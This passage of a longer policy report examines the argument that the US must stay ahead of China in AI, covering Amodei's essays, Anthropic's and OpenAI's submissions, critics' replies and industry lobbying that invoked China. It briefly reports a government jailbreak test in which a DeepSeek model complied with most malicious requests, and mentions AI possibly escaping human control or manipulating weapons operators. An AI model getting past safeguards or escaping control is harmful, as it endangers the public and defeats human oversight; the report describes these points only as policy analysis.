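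The coalition would then use its advantage, "even just a temporary one", as both a stick and a carrot. The stick would be military superiority, and the carrot would be a share of AI's benefits for any country that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually do better by giving up the contest. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed.

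He added a deadline in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei disputed the widespread view that the model's low cost proved chip controls had failed. He wrote that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was already falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older. He also argued that cheaper training would not reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on smarter models. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

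Amodei thought that if China got millions of chips, both it and the United States would have such systems, creating a "bipolar" world. If it did not, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while. He thought the outcome would depend on well-enforced export controls. In a footnote he wrote that the aim was to prevent military dominance, and that everyone, including people in China, should share AI's medical and scientific benefits.

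Amodei's next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out on 26 January 2026 and ran to 38 pages, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In it, he explains why the Chinese Communist Party worries him most and replies to people who find the danger exaggerated. He ranks democracies with advanced AI as his second concern, followed by undemocratic countries with large data centers, and then AI companies. He also sees a limit to what chip controls can achieve, writing that he doesn't think "anything more than a few years is possible" before China builds its own chips. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay "entirely consistent" with what Amodei had said before.

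Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, made the argument company policy. Anthropic thought the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from copying American models. It divided the competition into four parts: the capability of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It considered capability the most important.

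In June, Amodei proposed rules for the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment with one another, deny them to adversaries, coordinate safety regulation and reject AI-powered repression. Democracies would start the coalition, and other countries could join if they met its standards. He also called for binding regulation at home, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, under which outsiders would test the largest models and the government could block a release. Until then, Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws.

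### The argument as five premises

Amodei does not set his case out as a list, but it depends on five claims:

1. Powerful AI would give whoever controls it decisive military and economic power over those without it.
2. China could build such AI, and is the country most likely to overtake the United States.
3. The world would be worse off if an authoritarian government controlled the most powerful AI.
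4. Compute is the lever, because China cannot build powerful AI without large numbers of advanced chips, and the democracies control most of the supply.
5. A lead would give democracies time to make their own systems safe.

Democracies have a strong reason to stay ahead if AI brings decisive power, China could get that power, and authoritarian control of it would be worse than democratic control. Amodei wants to use chip controls to keep the lead. He also claims that a lead would give democracies time to develop AI more carefully. That claim distinguishes his position from a simple call to go faster, and without it he would have no answer to people who think the race itself is the danger.

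### Why he can fear a race and want a lead

In a *ChinaTalk* interview published on 5 February 2025, Schneider (2025) asked Amodei how he had come to support export controls when the AI safety community had warned about racing for years. "The two things aren't really opposed," Amodei replied. He was worried about a close race, in which the United States and China would be level at every stage and neither could justify stopping. With a two-year lead, he suggested, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead.

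A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei prefers to hold the rival back with export controls, because speeding up leaves less time for safety, which defeats the purpose of having a lead. He still expected to need some acceleration.

The two beliefs are therefore consistent, provided there is a lead and someone uses it to allow time for caution. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones, while Graylin's estimate was two to three months. A six-month delay could have used up that lead. Amodei's argument gives America a reason to widen the lead, but until it grows, there is very little time for caution.

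Amodei expected less from agreements with China because, he told Schneider, nothing binds two hostile states the way a law can bind every American lab. He still thought talks were worth trying, and imagined that treaties or shared goals might make AI "10% safer".

Amodei also said he had long believed in keeping America ahead and that "this is just the first time I'm talking about it". But he had made much the same argument to the Senate eighteen months earlier, before DeepSeek became famous and Trump returned to office.

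### Whether a lead brings decisive power

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei compares a country with powerful AI to an army of Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen, and says a country only three years behind could be in the swordsmen's position. He imagines a data center containing the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with ten million working on military strategy, ten million on making drones, and so on. A short lead could also grow, because each generation of AI can help design the next.

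Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts. He argues that one country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals, and that the drones Amodei describes would still need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines. Bauschard was responding to an essay Amodei published that September, but the objection applies equally to Amodei's earlier essays. Bauschard accepts that a specific gap could be dangerous, for example if China could use AI to attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor counter.

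Anthropic had already offered an example of this kind. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into critical American systems. The example is good evidence that a few months can matter in cybersecurity, but it falls far short of showing that a few months, or even three years, would decide a war.

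In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that any lead would last. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But competitors could see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making tools for decades, but those technologies depend on factories and manufacturing skill that are hard to copy. They also expect self-improving AI to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, which would let rivals catch up.

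Anthropic partly agrees with these critics. It writes in *2028* that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes "an ongoing contest for advantage" instead. This fits badly with Amodei's fear of a "runaway advantage", because a leader in self-improving AI that could pull away for good would have crossed something very like a finish line. If the contest instead continues indefinitely, a country that is behind in 2028 can recover, and the case for urgent action is weaker.

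The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, thinks Anthropic is far too confident about how quickly AI will change the balance of power. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compares the company's certainty to religious dogma. Anthropic says a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that electricity took decades to transform armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He traces Anthropic's estimate to a discussion of development cycles in the war in Ukraine, and says people have exaggerated how well AI works in drones there.

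Ding also jokes that transformative AI is "always two years away from being two years away", and asks why Amodei's date moved from 2026 to 2028. The date may not have moved, because in January 2025 Amodei forecast 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic says only that it expects such systems to have arrived by 2028. One reader replied that Ding hardly considers whether AI could improve itself. That objection became stronger in November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, though it based this on expected future models. Ding's point about armies still holds, because faster research in a lab does not retrain soldiers or build factories.

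Nuclear weapons are perhaps the most obvious reason to doubt that AI could let one great power dominate another. Amodei answers that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect a launch. He is not sure that any of this is possible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. Arbel and Tokson respond that many of China's nuclear systems, like those of the United States and Russia, are not on a network that AI could easily attack. Neither side can settle the question yet, so the claim that AI could bring such dominance is better read as a reason for precaution than as a forecast.

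### What China wants from AI

Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks Beijing is not racing to AGI. He told a House committee so on 16 April, citing some of the same government plans. He said Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government, and are particularly interested in robots and other physical uses.

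Spending plans are consistent with this account. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest about \$53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend \$650 billion in 2026 alone. According to Chan, China's closest equivalent to a Manhattan Project is its effort to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers.

This is strong evidence about Beijing's priorities, but Amodei's claim is about what China could do. Chan puts the best Chinese models only "several months or more" behind, and some Chinese labs do want to build AGI. A government that mainly wants better factories could still take control of a powerful system if one of its companies built it. China's aims matter more to whether America has to race at all, because a rival that isn't rushing to build AGI leaves more room to slow down.

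In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes China's plan as "fast follow". He says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it plans to accept models one or two years behind America's and try to win by using them better. He infers that most Chinese leaders do not believe in superintelligence, since they would otherwise find such a gap intolerable. He relied mostly on private conversations, so his account is weaker evidence than Chan's. If he is right, the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants to secure is roughly the gap China already planned to accept.

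Chan and Alexander both regard putting AI to use as a Chinese strength. Ding disagrees, pointing out that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate and arguing that the American military makes better use of private technology companies. If Ding is right, China would struggle to turn good models into power even if they matched America's. Alexander's view implies that China could gain a great deal of power from slightly worse models. On either view, a ranking of the best models is a poor guide to national strength. Anthropic concedes this when it warns that faster Chinese adoption could outweigh an American lead in capability.

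### Whether authoritarian control would be worse

Amodei fears autocracies in particular because dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI could do the watching and enforcing instead. He points to China's surveillance of the Uyghurs as an early version. A government could also do great harm without conquering anyone. Amodei imagines a world divided into blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where each government represses its own population and nobody can overthrow it.

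That example shows the limits of a lead. If AI only slightly worse than America's is good enough to control China's population, a two-year American lead would delay the repression by two years at most. Amodei suggests that a dominant coalition could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses, but he doesn't explain how it would do this inside another nuclear power.

Most critics accept that they would rather not live under Chinese AI, but they object to being given only two options. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* says, "I guess I would choose the US AI dystopia," then adds that there are other possibilities. Ding thinks Anthropic is repeating, in reverse, the mistake of people who expected the internet to spread democracy. He also doubts that the world will divide neatly into American and Chinese AI, since the American startup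 Perplexity already offers a Chinese model.

Others worry about what Anthropic's own government might do with AI. The Decoder reports that critics point to the company's \$200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps American immigration authorities track migrants. Amodei had already conceded the general risk, comparing armed democracies to an immune system that can turn on the body. He wants to rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, but his safeguards depend on governments agreeing to limit themselves.

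Bauschard raises the more basic objection that Amodei warns AI might escape human control, yet assumes when he discusses China that AI will obey whichever government owns it. If nobody can control the most powerful systems, it matters much less who builds them. Amodei's best reply is that some labs are more careful than others, and Anthropic offers figures to support this. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test using a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures concern misuse and disclosure, so they don't establish that American labs could control a system much more capable than today's.

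### Whether chips are the lever

The case for concentrating on chips is strongest in the short term. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Executives at top Chinese labs also say a chip shortage is holding them back. They are better placed to know than most outside critics, although they may be hoping for looser export controls.

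Other researchers argue that the controls backfire. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Alexander doubts this because researchers everywhere already have every reason to be efficient. He notes that its proponents never conclude that America should handicap its own labs to make them more inventive. Anthropic adds that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which also need chips.

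Chan's version of the objection is more persuasive. He thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the longer term. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 percent of the market before 2023. Some of that gain reflects the absence of the best American chips, so it is weak evidence about total output. But Chan also describes plans to increase advanced chip production fivefold within a year or two. Anthropic correctly answers that China was investing heavily in chips well before the controls. Chan agrees, but he says American restrictions made the effort far more urgent.

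Amodei conceded in 2025 that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years. He called that "almost irrelevant", because he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest. Much of the dispute over chip controls is therefore about when powerful AI will arrive. Ding, who thinks AI's main effects on national power may be a decade or more away, reasonably gives more weight to the long-term drawbacks.

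The controls may also not work as they stand. In January 2025 Amodei argued that China could hide \$1 billion of smuggled chips but would find it hard to hide \$10 billion or \$100 billion. A week later he told Schneider he was "less immediately concerned" about Chinese companies renting American chips in foreign data centers, since America could cut off their access at once. By May 2026 Anthropic wanted Congress and the administration to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers. It cited a criminal case over \$2.5 billion of diverted servers and a report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models in Southeast Asia.

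In January 2025, Amodei put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind. Sixteen months later, Anthropic still put the American lead at "at least several months", even though it believed the gap in compute was widening. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that more compute had produced a longer lead. Anthropic blames loopholes and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) for how close Chinese models have stayed. Chan accepts that Chinese labs use distillation but says it cannot fully explain their progress, because they also publish genuine innovations.

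Theft is another possible way around a chip shortage. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one participant objects that China could steal the first very powerful models almost immediately. Another replies that China would still lack the chips to run them on a competitive scale. That reply is sound if the power of such systems comes from running millions of copies, as Amodei believes, but it doesn't help much if a few copies could do serious damage.

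### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Opponents of AI regulation often say that any delay would let China overtake America. Amodei told Schneider that this argument was "absolutely correct" and proposed export controls as the solution. Alexander tried to measure the cost of regulation and found it tiny.

He starts with the budgets of two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, about \$5 million and \$15 million a year. Allowing for higher salaries, he guesses that similar work might cost a large company \$25 million, or 0.1 percent of the cost of training a model such as GPT-6, which he puts at \$25 billion or more. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure about tenfold, to 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for outside audits and technology to track where chips are. If America can train a model ten times larger than China's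 best, spending this 2 percent would reduce the lead to about 9.8 times.

Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. At that rate, a 2 percent cost would set American labs back by less than a week. Selling advanced chips to China would do far more damage. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that such sales would shrink America's compute advantage over China from between 10- and 30-fold to about twofold. Some safety rules might help America stay ahead, since better security makes it harder for China to steal models.

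These figures support Amodei's emphasis on chips but undercut his concession to opponents of regulation. America could require the tests and disclosures in the 2025 bills without a two-year lead, but it would need one to absorb the six-month delay he described to Schneider. That delay would use up between a quarter and a half of the lead Anthropic hopes to have by 2028.

A lead also helps only if someone decides to use it to be more cautious. *2028* describes the future Anthropic hopes for, in which the American lead is still growing, and one would not expect that if labs were using it this way. The paper recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI, none of which would make an American lab test anything. Within weeks of the paper, Amodei proposed compulsory testing, so he had not abandoned the idea. But in January he had complained that American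 policymakers had largely rejected even modest regulation, and in February Anthropic had said that it would not promise to pause while careless competitors were close behind.

Ding doubts that a large American lead would be safer. He cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding teams to a race can sometimes reduce the danger. That result concerns the number of competitors rather than the distance between them, so it supports him only indirectly. His stronger argument is that stricter chip controls would make cooperation with China harder, especially if an agreement relied on both sides checking each other's chips. Anthropic believes China will be more willing to talk about safety when America is far ahead, but both views are guesses about how Beijing would respond to pressure.

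Beijing might go beyond refusing to talk and use force. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Tegmark calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and against America's own security interests. Bauschard shares Werner's fear that China might move against Taiwan, and writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing "like a closing window". Arbel and Tokson fear that a country facing permanent defeat might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

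Amodei's own argument makes this danger more serious. If powerful AI could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, an American lead would threaten China's deterrent as much as a Chinese lead would threaten America's. Amodei's answer is to offer China a share of AI's benefits, and he says it might eventually join the coalition, if it stops competing and gives up AI-powered repression. But he has also raised the possibility that autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. Chinese leaders would probably read that as a demand that they give up power.

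### What evidence would change the argument

Four of the five premises are mainly empirical, though several concern future events. The claim about authoritarian control also involves a value judgment that evidence alone cannot settle.

| Premise | Evidence that would weaken it | Evidence that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings decisive power | Rivals keep catching up within months even when AI does most AI research | The leader's margin grows as AI takes over more of the research |
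| China could build it | Chinese labs fall steadily behind and Beijing does not intervene | A Chinese lab reaches an important capability first, or Beijing pools its compute for AGI |
| Authoritarian control would be worse | Democracies use AI against their own citizens with equally few checks | AI lets autocracies repress people with far fewer police and officials |
| Compute is the lever | Washington closes the loopholes and Chinese models stay just as close | The gap in models widens after enforcement improves |
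| A lead buys time for safety | America gains a long lead and its labs release models just as quickly | Labs delay a model for safety because they can afford to |

The claim about compute may be the easiest to test soon, because researchers can compare models from before and after governments change enforcement. The claim about decisive power is much harder to test, since the clearest proof would be a war or a successful threat.

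Amodei has also said that convincing evidence of danger would change his mind about the need to compete. He told Schneider that a "truly convincing demonstration" of danger to human civilization might persuade both the United States and China to pause. He did not think anyone had produced one by early 2025, and told people who wanted a pause that finding such evidence should be their "number one task". In January 2026 he still called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Eight months later he proposed slowing down, but by no more than the length of America's lead over China.

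## Policy submissions and lobbying that invoked China

In addition to Amodei's unsolicited essays, companies made the case about China in documents meant to get something from the government. In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go in its planned AI Action Plan, whose stated purpose was to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". NITRD, the federal program that handled the replies, published 10,068 of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replied within a week of one another. They were answering the same question for the same reader, so the audience can't explain why they used China so differently.

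### OpenAI's five requests

In a 15-page submission dated 13 March (OpenAI, 2025), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that DeepSeek's success showed America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He made five groups of requests and gave a reason involving China for each.

| Subject | What OpenAI wanted | The reason involving China |
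|---|---|---|
| State laws | Relief from state AI rules for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | States can enforce their rules more easily against American companies than Chinese ones |
| Export controls | Keep advanced chips from China, but let more countries buy American technology freely | China will press other countries to adopt its own systems |
| Copyright | Protect companies' freedom to train models on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the same material anyway |
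| Data centers and power | Public finance, faster permits and new transmission lines | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects the Communist Party backs |
| Government adoption | Faster security approval and purchasing of AI tools | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and military |

The China argument is strongest for export controls, which exist because of China. It is also fairly strong for power, since no country can train large models without electricity. But OpenAI used it to ask for specific favors, including a national security waiver from environmental review and priority for data centers when manufacturers allocate gas turbines and transformers. In a second submission, on 27 October, OpenAI (2025) called electricity "a strategic asset" that underpins America's advantage in AI.

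The copyright argument is much weaker. The American doctrine of fair use allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". That doesn't follow, because American companies could still pay for licenses. Licensing would take money and time, perhaps a great deal of both, but OpenAI did not estimate how much or compare it with the American lead.

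OpenAI did not estimate the cost of state laws either. It counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year and warned that a patchwork of rules could undermine American leadership. Scott Alexander roughly estimates that testing, audits and chip tracking would add about 2 percent to the cost of training a model. This suggests that safety rules by themselves would barely affect the American lead, although fifty sets of rules would certainly be more trouble than one. OpenAI proposed replacing the state laws with a "purely voluntary" federal partnership, less than two years after Altman had asked the Senate for compulsory licenses.

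### Counting the mentions

The journalist Yi-Ling Liu writes in Transformer that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in this submission and invoked it in every proposal. The count is correct if it includes "PRC" (People's Republic of China) and "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party). The word "China" appears three times.

The same count gives very different results for Anthropic (2025), which replied on 6 March, and Google (2025), which replied on 13 March, the same day as OpenAI.

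| | "China" or "Chinese" | "PRC" | "CCP" | Total | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 12 | 36 | 15 |
| Anthropic | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Google | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |

OpenAI's total falls to 33 if phrases such as "CCP-led China" count once instead of twice.

Liu's second claim needs a qualification. Lehane ties all five requests to China in his opening letter, which contains 19 of the 36 mentions. Of the other 17, ten are in the detailed proposals on export controls, four in those on copyright, two in those on infrastructure, and one, about espionage, in those on state laws. The pages on government adoption contain none. This pattern suggests that China had little influence on the design of most of these policies, though it isn't proof of anything improper, since one would expect an opening letter to give the reasons for a proposal.

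Anthropic mentioned China far less and asked for tougher chip rules. It wanted the US government to restrict the H20, which Nvidia was selling to China under the existing rules. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. Buyers in many countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about \$40 million, without a review, and Anthropic proposed lowering that limit. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted to move more countries into the group with the fewest restrictions.

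Anthropic also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and for AI tools throughout the federal government, without giving China as the reason. It wanted to keep the government's AI Safety Institute and thought the law should require developers to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks. It hoped, in its conclusion, that America would remain "dominant over China and our other adversaries". That one sentence meets this report's test for race rhetoric, so a low count can be misleading.

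Google mentioned China twice, both times in reference to Chinese holders of American patents. It wrote of "a global AI competition" without naming the competitor. It complained that export rules placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. Like OpenAI, it also asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models and for fair use to cover AI training. Google's submission shows that a company could make these requests to the same officials without bringing up the Chinese Communist Party.

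Altman had turned to race rhetoric eight months before the OpenAI submission, but the submission names China as the rival more bluntly than he usually did. Two months after it, his written testimony to the Senate did not mention China. Lehane's letter and Altman's testimony differ as much as some statements from different years do, which is a reason not to date a change of view from lobbying papers alone.

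### Who else had used the argument

Large technology companies were making this argument well before ChatGPT. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described in 2023 how they had invoked China to oppose antitrust and privacy laws and to support public spending on AI. When Zuckerberg testified before Congress in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included the claim that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, made a similar point in 2019.

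In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that antitrust bills in the House threatened national security. Twelve former security officials then sent a letter making much the same case. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or otherwise linked to big technology companies.

AI Now's best reply is that the companies were wrong about China. Beijing was taking antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent at the time and writing data protection rules. OpenAI made a similar assumption in 2025 when it wrote that there was "little doubt" Chinese AI developers would have unfettered access to data.

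Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell cover a longer period in a paper subtitled *Technology actors as power brokers in the US-China "AI Race"*. Rendall and colleagues cite it as an unpublished manuscript dated 28 April 2026. Liu announced the paper in May in a Transformer article largely based on it. She draws on newspaper advertisements, industry papers, essays, congressional hearings, government contracts, officials' careers and interviews with specialists on China. For each case, she shows who invoked the race, what policy they wanted and often what they stood to gain.

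Defense contractors invoked China to win a larger role for AI in the military. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a \$249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly \$800 million in 2021 to \$1.8 billion in 2024.

Under President Biden, a group of researchers, foundations and officials who thought AGI might be close used the race with China to argue for chip controls. Liu counts Amodei among those who promoted these ideas. Under President Trump, investors and companies with ties to the White House used the race to argue for less regulation and more exports. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu it was an "open secret" in Washington that adding the word China to a proposal gets it done.

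These cases are good evidence that people with very different interests found the argument useful. They don't show how often companies lobbied without mentioning China, because Liu collects examples of companies that did mention it. Google's submission would not stand out in such a search. The cases also cannot show that officials would have decided differently if nobody had mentioned China, or that the speakers were insincere. Liu accepts that some of them are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

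Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the researchers, had already called the race for global dominance largely "a fiction" and written that many of its promoters stood to benefit. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the passage.

Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds the Tarbell Center, where she is a resident journalist. The foundation works on global catastrophic risks, so it has some interest in discrediting an argument against safety rules. But it also funded CSET and RAND, two of the organizations that Liu says influenced the Biden policy she criticizes, and it once gave OpenAI \$30 million.

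### Campaigns against regulation

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". According to an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, opponents also relied widely on ordinary economic arguments about innovation, while national security arguments seemed to work best in Washington. California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, and OpenAI's 2025 submission cited it as an example of the laws companies needed protection from.

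Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has said that policymakers who favored regulating AI changed their tone when he brought up China, and began to talk about needing American companies to succeed. He has a stake in the issue, but he is admitting to something that critics of the industry had alleged. Responsible Statecraft also quotes Hashim as saying that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works", but he later co-wrote the study, so his remark is not independent support for it.

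In 2025, supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI also invoked China. Lawfare quotes a trade group leader, who called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements with a similar message that year.

That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised over \$100 million. Transformer reports that the policies it opposes include those that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The frontier labs' leaders were by then paying to elect politicians as well as trying to persuade them. Brockman's involvement does not make every message from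 the committee OpenAI's policy, however.

The most direct sign that the argument affected a decision came in May 2026. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes a voluntary framework under which companies would share new models with the government before releasing them. The White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. According to Lawfare, it called off the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump explained that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

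David Sacks, who had left as White House AI adviser in March, had called Trump that day to object. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk and Zuckerberg had also called Trump. Sacks believes that regulation hurts American technology companies and that the country may be in an existential race with China, so he had two reasons to oppose the order. Fortune did not report which reasons Musk and Zuckerberg gave. Trump publicly attributed the delay to the race with China, but this shows only that the race was an acceptable reason to give.

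The delay lasted twelve days, until Trump signed an order without a ceremony on 2 June. The order lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The White House stressed that companies would take part voluntarily and that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", as Fortune (2026) reported. It was not clear at the time how far the text differed from the one Trump had rejected, so the callers may have won important changes or only the delay.

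### Opposite policies, each in the name of winning

Anthropic wants tighter export controls and Nvidia wants looser ones, and each has told Washington that its policy would help America win. Sacks, whose views are close to Nvidia's, argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own chips. A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed tighter controls. When the Action Plan came out in July 2025, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations matched its own, but that strict export controls were still crucial to American leadership.

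The companies divided again in July 2026, this time over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese labs dominated this category, and one of their models, Kimi K3, had just come close to the best American systems. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organized an industry letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed it. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Huang argued that such models give American developers and cybersecurity teams more tools.

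Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined. Amodei replied on 27 July that his company had never called for a ban, and he described less capable open models as "a public good". He doubted that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would do much to stop hostile governments. But he wanted mandatory safety tests, and tighter controls on the chips and distillation that help China build powerful open models. The success of a Chinese model therefore led to opposite conclusions, that America should release more of its own models and that it should do more to stop China from building powerful ones.

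Commercial interest only partly explains who signed Huang's letter. Nvidia makes money when more people run AI on its chips, whoever built the model, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that cheap open ones undercut, so each company's position suits its business. But OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models, and they signed. They may have wanted good relations with Nvidia or the White House, or they may have agreed with the letter.

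### Usefulness and belief

A company can believe that China is a threat and also notice that saying so helps its lobbying. Lobbyists normally choose the reasons most likely to persuade their reader, and these may be true without being the ones that matter most to the company. The lobbying record is therefore weak evidence that anyone was lying about China.

One way to judge how much the China argument mattered to each request is to ask whether the company would still want the same policy if China had no AI industry. OpenAI would surely still want fair use protection, since copyright owners were suing it in American courts. It would also want faster permits, fewer state laws and more government customers, which Google requested while barely mentioning China. In these cases China was an additional argument for something the company already wanted. Anthropic's request to restrict exports of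 the H20 chip is different, because the policy has no purpose without China.

That does not prove Anthropic is more sincere than OpenAI. Chip controls cost Anthropic little, since it sells no chips, and they hold back competing Chinese labs. Its decision in September 2025 to refuse business from majority Chinese-owned companies is stronger evidence of belief, because it gave up revenue. OpenAI's March 2025 request for "strict export controls" to keep advanced chips out of China also cost it little, and by August Altman was telling reporters that his instinct was that such controls don't work.

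## What OpenAI's leaders said about races in private

On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles emails made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts.

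The rival in the early emails is Google, especially its lab DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world "or we will get whipped by Deepmind". In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they shared his fear of DeepMind's Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", but objected that his terms for running OpenAI could let Musk create one. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) lists reaching AGI before Google among the main reasons for founding OpenAI, though it describes Hassabis as more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries.

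Altman argued to Musk in 2015, much as he did in his 2024 op-ed, that AI is coming whatever anyone does, so the right people should build it first. The rival he wanted to beat was Google in 2015 and authoritarian governments in 2024. But even in private emails, Altman was writing to persuade. He wanted Musk's backing, and naming Google was a good way to get it.

OpenAI's founders planned to sound different in public. While drafting the launch announcement in November 2015, Brockman told Musk he wanted to shift the conversation toward "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He thought presenting OpenAI as a neutral group was the best way for it to become a leading research institution. He may well have believed in neutrality, but he also expected it to help with recruiting.

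### Why competing with Google took billions

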